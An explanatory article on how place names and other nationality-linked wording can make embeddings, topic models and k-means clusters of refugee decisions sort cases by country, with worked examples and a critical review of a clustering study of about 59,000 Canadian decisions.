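# Nationality-linked wording as a proxy for protected attributes in unsupervised text analysis

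## What are proxies, surface cues and unsupervised text analysis?

Unsupervised text analysis means finding groups, topics or features in documents without labels that say what to look for. Researchers use it when a collection is too large to read, such as the more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions analysed in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025). Decisions about people from one country tend to share a vocabulary, such as the names of its cities and armed groups. Software that groups documents by their words can therefore sort the decisions by country, and the analyst may take the groups for legal categories. It is not always obvious that this has happened or that it is a mistake.

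### Three invented decisions

A trader from Nigeria fears a gang in Benin City. The tribunal believes her but refuses the claim because she could live safely in Lagos. A shopkeeper from Mexico fears extortionists in Guadalajara. The tribunal believes him, asks whether he could live safely in Mérida, concludes that the extortionists would trace him there, and accepts the claim. A student from Nigeria says that police in Lagos detained him after a protest. The tribunal refuses the claim because his dates keep changing and it does not believe him.

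The trader and the shopkeeper come from different countries, but their cases depend on the same legal issue, called an internal flight alternative: whether the claimant could escape the danger by moving within the home country. The student comes from the same country as the trader and got the same result, but on a different issue. Should a model treat the trader's case as more similar to the shopkeeper's or the student's?

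A lawyer looking for precedents on relocation needs the trader's and the shopkeeper's cases, while a researcher collecting what tribunals have written about Lagos needs the trader's and the student's. Both requests are sensible, but the basic methods of unsupervised text analysis give users no way to specify which one they want.

### Why group decisions at all?

People look for similar cases mostly to check whether courts decide them consistently. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Similar cases ended alike 76% of the time before the same magistrate, but only about 55% of the time before different ones. The team used fields from court data, such as age, charge and earlier warrants, but no text, so two family assaults could look alike in the data even when the magistrate's notes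 described far worse violence in one of them. The team read 100 of the decisions that none of their good models could predict, and attributed every one to a form error, information from outside the county, or case details of this kind.

Full text should supply some of what the fields leave out. *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025) gives an example where grouping decisions by legal issue is clearly useful. In 2006 and 2007, two senates of the Czech Constitutional Court disagreed on whether the right against self-incrimination protects suspects from sanctions, such as fines, for refusing to cooperate when police collect DNA samples. A later petition on the same question triggered a rare unification procedure, which ended in a common position in 2010. The keywords in the court's database differ across these decisions, so a keyword search could easily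 miss the conflict.

Text can also bring in information the user doesn't want. *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* (Hosseini Sereshgi, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard for the New Orleans criminal courts that lists cases similar to the one the user opens. For each case, the system combines the clerk's notes with the charges, bond amounts, and the defendant's age, gender and race in a single document. According to a footnote, this is a first pass that does not yet consider potential bias or give extra weight to legally relevant concepts. A user checking whether a Black defendant's bond was unusual may therefore see cases that the software picked partly because those defendants were also Black. If the court generally sets higher bonds for Black defendants, this comparison would hide the disparity.

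### From words to groups

The simplest way to compare documents is to count their words. Suppose only four words matter. The trader's decision contains "Lagos" and "relocate" six times each, the shopkeeper's contains "Mérida" and "relocate" six times each, and the student's contains "Lagos" and "inconsistent" six times each. Cosine similarity, a common measure for comparing such lists of counts, is 1 when two lists are proportional and 0 when they have no word in common. The trader's decision scores 0.5 with both the shopkeeper's and the student's, so raw counts don't show which of the two it resembles more.

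TF-IDF weighting breaks the tie. It multiplies the count of a word in a document by a factor that grows with the word's rarity in the collection:

$$\text{tf-idf}_{t,d} = \text{tf}_{t,d} \times \log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

Here tf is the number of times term *t* occurs in document *d*, *N* is the number of documents, and *n* is the number of documents that contain the term. The logarithm is the inverse document frequency, which Karen Spärck Jones proposed in 1972. Robertson's *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* explains the intuition that a word found in many documents does little to tell them apart. According to the textbook page *Tf-idf weighting* (2008), tf-idf gives the highest weights to words that occur many times within a small number of documents, and place names often fit that description. Suppose the collection holds 1,000 decisions, each of the two city names occurs in 50, and "relocate"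 and "inconsistent" occur in 400 each. With base-10 logarithms, the inverse document frequency is 1.30 for the cities and 0.40 for the other words. The trader's decision now scores 0.91 with the student's and 0.09 with the shopkeeper's. If the city names and the legal words swapped frequencies, the two scores would swap too.

Word counts treat "Lagos" and "Nigeria" as unrelated. A topic model exploits the fact that they keep turning up together. In the simplest kind, latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic is a probability distribution over the vocabulary and every document is a mixture of topics. Blei, in *Introduction to Probabilistic Topic Models*, explains it through an imaginary writing process: draw a mixture of topics for the document, then for each word draw a topic from that mixture and a word from that topic. The probability of word *w* in document *d* is therefore

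$$P(w \mid d) = \sum_{k} \theta_{d,k}\,\beta_{k,w}$$

where θ is the share of topic *k* in the document and β is the probability of the word within the topic. Fitting the model means running this process backwards, from the words to the topics that probably produced them. The trader's decision might come out as half a topic of "Lagos, Nigeria, Benin" and half a topic of "relocate, safe, city". Blei fitted twenty topics to the *Yale Law Journal*, and one of them gathered "contract", "breach" and "parties", although the algorithm had no information about law. It would have had no information about countries either.

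A topic full of place names can follow nationality and also mark out a real type of legal case. Jarlner, in *Using topic modelling to explore case summaries*, applied a related method to 731 summaries from the Danish Refugee Appeals Board, 298 of them about applicants from Somalia. Of the fifteen topics at the level Jarlner examined, two were more probable in the Somali cases than in others. One contained words for Somalia and the armed group al-Shabaab, and the other related to changed circumstances in the centre and south of the country. The summaries that scored highest on these topics were largely re-examinations of temporary residence permits after a new assessment of safety there.

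An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, made so that texts the model treats as similar lie close together. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build one. A neural network pretrained on large amounts of text produces a vector for each word in its context, and a pooling step merges these into one vector for the whole text. Further training on pairs of related texts, such as the title and body of a web page, then moves the vectors of paired texts closer together and those of unrelated texts apart. "She could move to Lagos" and "relocation to Lagos is viable" should end up near each other although they share few words. Their distance from "he could move to Mérida" depends on the training pairs, and a title and its body usually concern the same country as well as the same subject.

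Clustering groups documents by closeness. In k-means, the analyst picks the number of groups, *k*. The algorithm starts from *k* provisional centres, assigns each document to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its documents, and repeats until nothing changes. No step increases the total squared distance between documents and their centres, but a different start can lead to a better grouping. On a plane with country wording on the horizontal axis and issue wording on the vertical, the three decisions might lie at (0, 0) for the trader, (0, 1) for the student and (3, 0) for the shopkeeper. With two clusters, pairing the trader with the student gives a total of 0.5, pairing the trader with the shopkeeper gives 4.5, and pairing the student with the shopkeeper gives a higher total still. The best clusters therefore follow country. If stretching the vertical axis moves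 the student to (0, 4), the first two totals become 8 and 4.5, and the best clusters follow the legal issue. The analyst's choice of embedding fixes these distances before k-means begins.

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) connects these methods. It shows that if documents are mixtures of topics, and a document's embedding is the average of its word embeddings, then a cluster is a set of documents with similar mixtures. But in the invented decisions each mixture is half country and half issue, so the trader's overlaps equally with the shopkeeper's and the student's, and the theorem gives no reason to group the trader's decision with one rather than the other.

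### Proxies, surface cues and legal content

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as nationality, ethnic origin or sex, for which the law restricts differences in treatment. Nationality here means country of citizenship or origin. A proxy is a feature that stands in for a protected attribute because the two are statistically associated. "Lagos" is an imperfect proxy for Nigerian nationality, since a tribunal might also mention the city in the claim of a Ghanaian who once worked there. The New Orleans dashboard needs no proxy for race because race is one of its inputs. If its designers deleted that field, any charge or clerk's phrase correlated with race could still act as a proxy.

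A surface cue is a feature of wording that a model can use without representing the reasoning in the text. Examples are place names, demonyms (words like "Nigerian") and stock phrases. Nationality-linked wording consists of surface cues that occur much more often in texts about people from one country than in texts about people from others. Many surface cues are unrelated to nationality. For example, a phrase that one judge puts into every refusal indicates which judge wrote the text.

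Legal content means the facts, rules and reasons that bear on the outcome under the applicable law. The same word often carries legal content and serves as a surface cue. In the trader's case, "Lagos" is highly relevant legally because it names the place where she would have to be safe. It is also a proxy for her nationality, and a model can use it as a surface cue by matching her case to the student's without using anything either tribunal found about the city. A list of suspect words therefore can't separate surface cues from legal content.

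### Three claims that are easy to confuse

If an analyst reports that a model "picks up nationality", that could mean that the representation contains nationality, so someone could predict a claimant's country from the numbers alone better than by guessing. It could also mean that a cluster follows nationality, so claimants from one country land in one group more often than expected from their share of the collection. Or a reader could take it to mean that the tribunal decided as it did because of nationality, and would have decided differently if the claimant had an otherwise equivalent case but came from another country.

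A representation can contain information about nationality even when no cluster corresponds to it. In the stretched version of the k-means example, the horizontal position still identifies every claimant's country, but the clusters correspond to the legal issue.

A cluster that follows nationality also does not show why anyone won or lost. If the trader and the student are in one cluster and the shopkeeper is in the other, the Nigerian cluster has a grant rate of zero and the Mexican one has a rate of 100%. These rates do not reflect the reasons given for the refusals, which were a safe city in one case and shifting dates in the other. Nor does the grouping show whether a Mexican with the student's testimony would have fared better. Clustering can also miss real discrimination. A decision-maker who disbelieves people from one country might paste the same paragraph on credibility into every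 refusal, regardless of nationality, and clusters built on that wording would not separate the countries.

Explaining why the tribunal decided as it did requires evidence about comparable claimants and the reasons for treating them differently. Barale and colleagues similarly treat a disparity in outcomes as unfair only when legitimate, legally salient factors cannot account for it. Refugee law requires an assessment of risk in a particular country, and Lagos may be safe for the trader when Mérida is not safe for the shopkeeper. An analyst therefore cannot assume that nationality is irrelevant and count every trace of it as bias.

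## What happened when 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions were clustered?

In a June 2025 study, Barale and colleagues used AsyLex, a collection of 59,112 documents from Canada's refugee system, to test whether machine learning can tell unfair differences in outcome from lawful ones. They clustered the texts, compared grant rates across groups of cases, and trained models to predict outcomes. The clustering produced two groups with very different grant rates, and claimants from some countries fell mostly into one of them. The researchers called the country pattern a "surface signal" and concluded that none of their methods could reliably assess fairness.

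### Which documents are in AsyLex?

The documents date from 1996 to 2022 and come from the Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII). Barale and colleagues report that 27.1% granted refugee status and 72.9% refused it. That grant rate is low for Canada. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) cites a November 2025 brief that gives a five-year average acceptance rate of 63% at the Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that decides these claims.

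One reason for the gap may be that CanLII has only a selection of the Board's decisions. According to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Decisions* page, the Board makes about 70,000 refugee and immigration decisions a year, which is more than AsyLex holds for 27 years. Barale and colleagues say the other refugee cases are unpublished for privacy reasons, and warn that the sample may over-represent some judges, regions or groups of claimants. Another reason is that many of the documents are appeals, and most of the people in them have already been refused once. A claimant refused by the Board's Refugee Protection Division can usually go to its Refugee Appeal Division, which looks at the merits again and can accept new evidence.

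Appeal division decisions can make up at most about 55% of the AsyLex dataset. *AsyLex* (Barale, Klaisoongnoen and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, gives yearly counts that add up to about 26,700 documents from 2012 or earlier. The oldest appeal division decision in the open collection of Canadian case law described in *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) dates from February 2013. *AsyLex* reports a much higher appeal division share, 92.19%, because it counts only the 23,022 documents in which the tribunal was detected.

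Some of the others are first-instance refugee decisions, but there don't seem to be enough of those to account for the rest. The Refugee Law Lab's *Bulk Legal Datasets* page lists about 12,500 for 2002 to 2020. Even if all of them were from before 2013, more than 14,000 of AsyLex's older documents would remain unexplained, unless the list is badly incomplete.

How the team collected the documents probably explains this. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2023), in *Automated Refugee Case Analysis*, describe searching the Board's CanLII collection for the word "refugee". Because the Board's own name contains that word, the search probably also returned decisions by its Immigration Appeal Division, which hears disputes about family sponsorship and removal orders. One of the two sample records in the dataset paper comes from that division. The second most frequent phrase that the team's software extracted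 as a description of claimants was "canadian citizen", which fits somebody sponsoring a spouse better than a refugee claimant.

The outcome data are also incomplete. The dataset's creators labelled 1,682 outcomes by keyword search and manual review. A classifier processed another 30,944 documents and marked 5,971 of them "uncertain". Together, these methods produced 26,655 documents with a clear outcome, of which 26.3% are grants. The 2025 study uses the same 26.3% as the average when it compares groups of claimants, so at least some of its outcome figures probably describe less than half of the collection.

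### How the clustering worked

The team first removed duplicates and common words, using its own stop-word list. It then embedded the full text of each decision with OpenAI's commercial model text-embedding-3-small, ran k-means with two clusters, and checked whether the clusters were associated with outcomes, judges, legal grounds or claimant characteristics. The team does not report how it chose two clusters, or whether different starting points or a third cluster would have changed the results. It acknowledges that the choice of embedding model, algorithm and settings can produce patterns with no legal meaning.

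A full decision includes the ruling itself, in words such as "the appeal is dismissed", so some association between clusters and outcomes is to be expected, whatever else the embedding picks up. The team may also have cut long decisions short, because OpenAI's model accepts roughly 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and the dataset paper's chart of document lengths extends to 16,000. If so, it lost their endings, where the authors say the substantive legal reasoning usually appears.

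The team repeated the exercise on 592 decisions by six decision-makers. Three had refused every claim. The other three had above-average grant rates and made all 165 grants in the subset. The team reports that grant rates differed between the two groups (chi-square test, p = 1.76 × 10⁻²⁷). This adds little, because the team had chosen the decision-makers for that difference.

### What the clusters contained

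In the full collection, grants made up 7.2% of cluster 1 and 40.6% of cluster 2. Cluster 2 contained 89.3% of all grants, which sounds like a near-perfect separation until one works out how big the cluster is. With an overall grant rate of 27.1%, its share of the decisions is

$$\frac{0.893 \times 0.271}{0.406} \approx 0.60$$

So a random split into groups of these sizes would already have put 60% of the grants in cluster 2. For every 1,000 decisions, the reported percentages imply the following:

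| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 29 | 242 |
| Refusals | 375 | 354 |
| Total | 404 | 596 |

Cluster 1 consists almost entirely of refusals, while cluster 2 contains nearly all the grants and about half of the refusals. Refusals outnumber grants in both clusters, so refusal is the best prediction for a case in either one.

In a keyword analysis, the authors found more language about credibility in cluster 1 and more about family ties and vulnerability in cluster 2. Their explanation is that tribunals often refuse claims because they do not believe the claimant, and they word these refusals in fairly uniform language, whereas the reasons for granting a claim vary more.

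Another explanation is the mix of tribunals. Immigration appeals often depend on whether a marriage is genuine or how much hardship a removal would cause a family, so they should contain many words about family ties. K-means may have mostly separated refugee cases from immigration cases. Barale and colleagues did not test this, and their published figures are not enough to confirm it or rule it out.

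In the six-judge subset, judges who had refused everyone wrote 85.8% of the decisions in cluster 1, and the higher-grant judges wrote 98.1% of those in cluster 2. At least 85.8% of the 592 decisions were therefore in the cluster written mostly by their own group of judges. Part of this match may reflect outcomes, since one group refused everyone. It could also come from the judges' style, the kind of case they heard or where their claimants came from.

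In the subset, claimants from China and India, the two most common countries of origin in AsyLex, appeared "overwhelmingly" in cluster 2. In the full collection, Nigerian and Haitian cases leaned towards a single cluster, by 9% and 13% respectively. The authors don't give counts for China and India, or say which cluster the Nigerian and Haitian cases leaned towards or what the percentages are relative to. If they are percentage points above cluster 2's 60% share, then 69% of the Nigerian cases and 73% of the Haitian ones were in that cluster. That would be a real tendency, but far from a sorting by country, since more than a quarter of each group would be in the other cluster.

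Barale and colleagues found no significant association between the clusters and the year of decision, the hearing city, the claimant's gender, the involvement of minors or references to LGBTQIA+ claimants (p > 0.05 for each). The result for year is hard to reconcile with the change in the grant rate, which was 2.5% in 2000 and 40.1% in 2012. If year were related to the clusters only through outcomes, cluster 2 should contain about 50% of the decisions from 2000 and 65% of those from 2012, and a test on tens of thousands of documents should detect that difference. Maybe the team ran these tests on the 592-decision subset, where real differences are easier to miss. Even if this division into two clusters did not follow gender or year, the embedding may still contain information about both.

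The clusters also differed in the legal grounds cited. The Refugee Convention protects people who fear persecution because of race, religion, nationality, membership of a particular social group or political opinion. In the full collection, decisions in cluster 1 more often cited social group and political opinion, and those in cluster 2 religion and social group. In the subset, race was 33.3% more common as a ground in cluster 2. These differences were statistically significant (p < 10⁻⁴), but the authors call the alignment between clusters and legal grounds only partial.

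The link between the clusters and legal grounds might be stronger than it looks. The study used software to extract legal grounds from the text. When the dataset's creators tested their extraction model, it found 43% of the passages that stated a ground, and only 60% of the passages it flagged were correct. For place names, both figures were above 96%. Because of this difference in accuracy, clusters that followed law and country equally well would still appear to follow country more closely.

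### Why the authors call citizenship a surface signal

The term comes from their general objection to clustering legal texts, which is that similar language need not mean similar law. They think the two often don't match in refugee cases because most of a decision is not reasoning. Pages of narrative and procedure may precede the few paragraphs that explain the result. Shared place names in those pages could then make decisions look similar, as "Lagos" did for the trader's and the student's decisions.

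This is a plausible account of how country words shape a document's vector, but the study contains no direct evidence for it. The team did not mask country names and cluster again, use a probe to measure how much nationality information the embeddings held, or compare claimants from different countries who appeared before the same judge or relied on the same ground. Without such a check, one can't tell whether Haitian cases clustered together because of place names or because many of them raised the same legal issue. In the second case, at least part of the signal would not be "surface".

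The overlap between clusters and judges makes it harder to tell what grouped the cases. The cluster with most of the Chinese and Indian claimants also contains nearly all the decisions by judges with higher grant rates. If these judges heard most of the Chinese and Indian cases, their habitual phrasing alone could have put those claimants in one cluster. Country words could also have grouped the cases, which would have put these judges' decisions together as a result. A third possibility is that these judges sat in the Immigration Appeal Division and heard sponsorship disputes, in which case the type of dispute could explain the cluster with little influence from phrasing or country words. Barale and colleagues acknowledge that judge, location and origin may be confounded, and that some judges may specialise in particular countries.

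### How the other two methods compare

Grant rates differed widely in almost every comparison. Individual judges' rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Ottawa's rate was 28.4% lower than Winnipeg's, although the dataset paper's percentages imply that only about 135 documents had a known hearing in Winnipeg. Differences between cities persisted after the authors controlled for the main countries of origin. The grant rate was 20% for women, 16.4% for minors and 12.2% for LGBTQIA+ claimants, compared with an average of 26.3%.

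The paper lists no grant rates by country, so readers can't check whether the Nigerian and Haitian cases had unusual outcomes. It reports that the low-grant judges granted 0% of claims when they cited nationality as the legal ground, but these judges granted no claims on any ground.

To predict outcomes, the team trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, on different sets of extracted features. They reported accuracy and macro F1. The F1 score for an outcome combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for grants and refusals.

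| Features given to the model | Macro F1 (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 61.6 | 73.2 |
| Claimant information, including citizenship | 76.7 | 73.0 |
| Location nouns and adjectives | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| Legal grounds, credibility and other explanations | 82.1 | 74.1 |
| All features | 89.8 | 79.1 |
| All features, six-judge subset | 93.8 | 77.0 |

The authors describe 93.8% as the highest accuracy in the text, but in their table it is an F1 score, and the corresponding accuracy is 77.0%. Predicting refusal every time would be right for 72.1% of that subset. A more serious problem is that macro F1 is higher than accuracy in almost every row. A model choosing between two outcomes cannot have a macro F1 above its accuracy on the same cases, so the two columns must come from different predictions.

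The team balanced the classes by oversampling, which usually means repeating some cases. If copies of one decision were in both the training and validation data, they would inflate the F1 scores, but the paper does not give enough detail to confirm this. The accuracies seem more believable. In the dataset paper, models that predicted outcomes from cover-page information reached 72% to 75% accuracy, with a macro F1 of at most 67.8%.

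The table is weaker evidence for a nationality proxy than the F1 scores suggest. By F1, location words are nearly as informative as the legal explanations, but their accuracy is only 0.6 percentage points higher than that of always predicting refusal, compared with 1.2 points for the explanations.

The authors also measured how much each kind of feature contributed to the full model. Contextual features such as judge, dates, tribunal and hearing city contributed 37%, and legal citations, procedure and evidence contributed 31%. Demographic features, including country of origin, contributed 15%, and credibility, legal grounds and explanations together contributed another 15%. Gender, age and LGBTQIA+ status together made up 5.6%, so country of origin presumably accounted for much of the remaining demographic share of about nine points.

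The hearing date was the top feature in the ranking. Barale and colleagues read the ranking as a sign that the model depends on context more than law. That may be right, but this measure of importance tends to favour features with many distinct values, such as dates, and the software extracted legal grounds poorly. Refugee appeals also only begin around 2013 in this collection, so the date helps a model predict the type of case.

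A neural network trained on the full text did much better, with 94.9% accuracy, but the full text includes the ruling, which is a serious problem. In the dataset paper, a classifier given only extracted statements of the result, about five tokens long on average, reached 99.3%. A network with access to the whole decision could rely on the same words without learning anything about the reasons for the ruling.

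The three methods gave different results about which factors matter. Year affected grant rates and predictions but not the clusters, and city affected only grant rates. Country was the only claimant characteristic that corresponded to the clusters. The authors take these discrepancies as a sign that the methods are unreliable. To some extent, though, the methods measure different things. If women had a lower grant rate but decisions about them used much the same vocabulary as decisions about men, we should expect a difference in outcomes with no matching cluster.

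### A stronger reading

In *The Judge Variable*, published a month later, Zambrano (2025) draws a much bolder conclusion from the same results, presenting them as confirmation that the judge matters more than the law. In Zambrano's view, the models rely on illegitimate signals, above all the judge's identity, and the outcome depends less on the merits than on luck in who hears the case. Zambrano's own study covers child custody in French appeal courts. For each of 13 judges, it compares models trained on that judge's past rulings with models trained on the pooled rulings of other judges. With random forests, the model trained on the judge's own rulings did better on that judge's held-out cases for all 13 judges. With two other kinds of model, it did better for 9 of the 13.

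Some of the Canadian results do suggest that outcomes depend on the judge. Grant rates vary enormously between judges, and judge identity ranked above the legal explanations in the importance scores. But in the prediction table, judge identity alone has the lowest F1 of any feature set. Zambrano's main evidence from the six-judge subset is that F1 rose from 89.8% to 93.8%, supposedly because the model had learned the habits of extreme judges, but test accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.0%.

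Zambrano also relies on the finding that LGBTQIA+ claimants and minors did better before the higher-grant judges, by 54% and 20%. If the comparison is with the judges who refused everyone, these figures are the higher-grant judges' grant rates for the two groups. Those judges made all 165 grants among the 592 decisions, so their overall grant rate must be above 27.9%. Minors, at 20%, would then have done worse than the average claimant before the same judges.

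The bigger weakness is in the argument about luck. Luck can explain the gap between judges only if they hear similar cases, as they would under random assignment. Barale and colleagues infer from their data that the assignment was not random, and Zambrano quotes this as a sign of bias in the system. But judges who mainly hear weaker claims, or claims from countries where the danger is lower, should also have lower grant rates. Barale and colleagues allow for this. They describe their findings as patterns within the dataset, and write that differences between judges may reflect systemic problems, lawful discretion or the merits of the cases.

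## How does nationality get into text vectors and clusters?

Barale and colleagues did not establish which words caused claimants from the same country to cluster together. Place names are the obvious candidates, but nationality can also affect a vector through text that names no country, such as a translator's habitual phrasing. There is good evidence for some of these routes, while others are plausible but seem to have no published measurements in refugee decisions.

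### Words that point to a country

Nationality enters text vectors and clusters most directly through country names and demonyms, which software finds easily. AsyLex's extraction model was much better at finding place names than legal grounds. An embedding model may well have a similar imbalance, because a country has one or two usual names, while a tribunal can say in many ways that it does not believe someone.

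The names of cities, parties and armed groups carry much of the same information as country names. The Danish topic model put al-Shabaab in the same topic as words for Somalia, so deleting "Somalia" from those summaries would have left a strong clue to nationality.

Bingham, Arussy and Aran, in *SOMnibus*, demonstrate this kind of redundancy in data that contain no documents. They withheld age and income from two large datasets, the World Values Survey and a census file on incomes, and trained a self-organizing map, an unsupervised method that places similar records near each other on a grid. The maps still ordered people by the withheld attributes, with rank correlations of up to 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. Clusters built on the maps were demographically skewed. PCA and UMAP, which are more widely used, typically stayed below 0.23, so the effect depends heavily on the method.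 Age and income have a natural order, which nationality lacks, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But it does show that unsupervised output can still reflect an attribute left out of the input.

Personal names are another plausible clue, since a surname can suggest a country. Even when a tribunal redacts the claimant's name, its decision may name relatives or local officials. How much these names affect clusters of refugee decisions is unknown.

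The evidence is much better for language. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) embedded German and French summaries of the same leading Swiss court decisions. The vectors varied most along a direction that separated the two languages almost exactly. Because each decision was summarized in both languages, differences in law or facts can't explain the separation.

Fan and colleagues point out that language can stand in for topic or geography. In a collection that mixed English and French decisions from Canada, for example, French would probably be a proxy for Haitian nationality. An all-English collection would contain weaker traces of nationality, such as a remark that the claimant testified through a Yoruba interpreter.

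### Passages and phrasing that documents share

Two decisions on different legal issues can contain the same page of text about conditions in Nigeria. Tribunals rely on reports about the claimant's country, and a decision-maker who has summarised a report has good reason to reuse the summary, so this probably happens at least sometimes. But the Canadian study did not count repeated passages, so their effect on its clusters is unknown.

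A judge's stock text can become a proxy for nationality without mentioning any country. For example, a judge might hear 100 cases, 60 of them with Chinese claimants, in a collection where 10% of all claimants are Chinese. If this judge uses a phrase in every decision and no other judge uses it, a decision containing that phrase has a 60% chance of involving a Chinese claimant, compared with 10% for the whole collection. Reused text may be one reason the clusters in the Canadian six-judge subset matched groups of judges, but the study did not test this.

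The claimant's own account can also pick up other people's wording. In the United States, asylum seekers must apply in English on Form I-589 and may attach a written declaration telling their story. Rud (2024), in *Asylum and the Politics of Listenership*, describes how interpreters, translators, lawyers, advocates and other migrants all influence the account, although officials judge the applicant as its sole author. Rud examined how participants construct these narratives together during two years of fieldwork with a mutual aid group whose monthly clinics help people who have no lawyer file their applications.

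There is documentary evidence that other people help write applicants' stories. The link to nationality is plausible but less certain. People who speak the same language probably often go to the same few interpreters and form preparers, whose favourite English phrases would then recur in claims from one country.

### Why rare words count for more

Common methods tend to give these words a lot of weight. In TF-IDF, a word's rarity factor is multiplied into a similarity score twice, once for each document. In a collection of 1,000 decisions, 200 from China and 10 from Eritrea, where each country's name occurs only in its own cases, the factors are 0.70 for "China" and 2.00 for "Eritrea" with base-10 logarithms. If two decisions each mention their shared country once, this adds 0.49 to the score of the Chinese pair and 4.00 to that of the Eritrean pair, before any adjustment for length. "Canada",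 which occurs in every decision, adds nothing. A shared country therefore raises the similarity score more when fewer claimants come from that country.

Topic models group words that often occur together. The place names of one country occur together in that country's cases and seldom anywhere else, whereas a word like "credible" appears in cases from every country. Fan and colleagues quote Thompson and Mimno, who observed more generally in a 2018 study of topic models that when a collection combines several sources, the most prominent patterns tend to repeat its known structure. A collection of refugee cases combines countries in much the same way.

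Word embeddings also depend on which words occur together. Freyaldenhoven analyses an idealised embedding in which the inner product of the vectors for words *v* and *u* is

$$\beta_v^\top \beta_u = \frac{P(v,u)}{P(v)\,P(u)} - 1$$

Here *P(v,u)* is the probability that two words drawn separately from the same document are *v* and *u*. The result is zero if the words occur independently and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance.

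This formula breaks the tie between the trader, the student and the shopkeeper. Suppose 5% of the decisions are Nigerian and 5% are Mexican. Relocation is the issue in 40% of decisions and credibility in a different 40%, with the same mix of issues in every country. All decisions are equally long. "Lagos" occurs only in the Nigerian decisions, "Mérida" only in the Mexican ones, and each of the two legal words only in decisions on its own issue. Each word appears the same number of times in every decision that uses it.

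The inner product of "Lagos" with itself is then 1/0.05 − 1 = 19, and the same is true of "Mérida". Their inner product with each other is −1 because they never share a document, so the squared distance between them is 19 + 19 + 2 = 40. The same calculation for "relocate" and "inconsistent" gives 1.5 + 1.5 + 2 = 5.

If a decision's vector is the average of the vectors for one country word and one issue word, the squared distance between the trader's and the student's decisions is 1.25, while the distance between the trader's and the shopkeeper's is 10. The topic mixtures overlap equally in both pairs, but country still dominates because each country appears less often than each issue.

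Real embeddings are more complicated than this calculation. The widely used word2vec method fits a logarithm of the probability ratio, and Freyaldenhoven proves that it recovers the same geometry only up to a distortion. The proofs do not cover a commercial neural network like the one Barale and colleagues used. The calculation gives a reason to expect country to influence the vectors, but it can't be used to predict how strong that influence was in AsyLex.

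The pull towards geography can be useful, for example when forecasting employment. Freyaldenhoven had a language model write 500-word economic descriptions of 363 US metropolitan areas, embedded them and ran k-means. The clusters had recognisable themes, such as resource extraction or growth in the Sunbelt, the warm southern part of the country. They separated local employment trends more sharply than clusters based on the industry and demographic variables economists normally choose.

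Freyaldenhoven also shows that controlling for an embedding in a regression amounts to controlling for the document's topic mixture. This can be a problem for a fairness study that compares Nigerian and Mexican claimants "with similar texts". If the mixture includes a Nigerian topic and a Mexican topic, few decisions on Nigerian claimants will have mixtures similar to those on Mexican claimants, so the study will have few cases to compare.

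### What a similarity score adds together

According to Fan and colleagues, developers who train an embedding model on pairs of related texts often fill each batch from a single source, so that the model has to distinguish texts by meaning. This can also leave different sources in separate regions of the embedding space, especially when few pairs connect them. The same could happen to countries if the training pairs rarely join, for example, a text about Nigeria to one about Mexico.

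Fan and colleagues write the embedding *X* of a document as a sum of four parts:

$$X = B_z Z + B_c C + B_u U + \varepsilon$$

*Z* is the content of interest, *C* is the observed confounders (recorded attributes such as source or language), *U* is the unobserved confounders, and ε is noise. The matrices *B* determine the direction and strength of each part's effect on the vector. For a lawyer looking for texts about similar legal issues, *Z* would be the issue and *C* would include nationality. If the collection doesn't record who translated the testimony, the translator's style is part of *U*.

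The usual measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For two documents, 0 and 1, it becomes

$$x_0^\top x_1 = z_0^\top \Gamma_{zz} z_1 + c_0^\top \Gamma_{cc} c_1 + u_0^\top \Gamma_{uu} u_1 + \text{cross terms} + \text{noise terms}$$

where Γ is the product of two loading matrices, for example $\Gamma_{zz} = B_z^\top B_z$. Only the first term measures similarity in content. The second is large and positive when the documents share a strongly represented attribute, such as nationality, and the third does the same for things nobody recorded. Cross terms appear when the model stores content and confounders in overlapping directions. A decision about relocation could then look slightly Nigerian whatever country it concerned.

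A small example of this mixing leaves out *U* and the noise and gives each document two coordinates, one for legal issue and one for country. The trader is at (1, 2), the student at (−1, 2) and the shopkeeper at (1, −2). A fourth claimant, a Mexican baker whom the tribunal does not believe, is at (−1, −2). Multiplying the trader's coordinates by the student's gives −1 for issue and 4 for country, a total of 3. For the trader and the shopkeeper, the products are 1 and −4, a total of −3. Dividing each total by the product of the two vectors' lengths, which is 5 for both pairs, gives cosine similarities of 0.6 and −0.6. A user who sees only the 0.6 can't tell that it consists of −0.2 for issue and 0.8 for country.

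Fan and colleagues assume that content and confounders are uncorrelated. This simplifies the algebra but is doubtful in refugee law, where some legal issues arise more often for some countries than for others. So part of what an analyst assigns to *C* may belong in *Z*.

### When k-means follows country

K-means with two clusters divides the same four documents by country. This puts the centres at (0, 2) and (0, −2), and each document is at a squared distance of 1 from its centre, for a total of 4. Dividing them by issue puts the centres at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with a squared distance of 4 for each document and a total of 16. With the legal issue kept at ±1, only the width of the country gap needs to change for the result to flip:

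| Country coordinate | Squared error if split by country | Squared error if split by issue | Better split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 4 | 16 | Country |
| ±1 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| ±0.5 | 4 | 1 | Issue |

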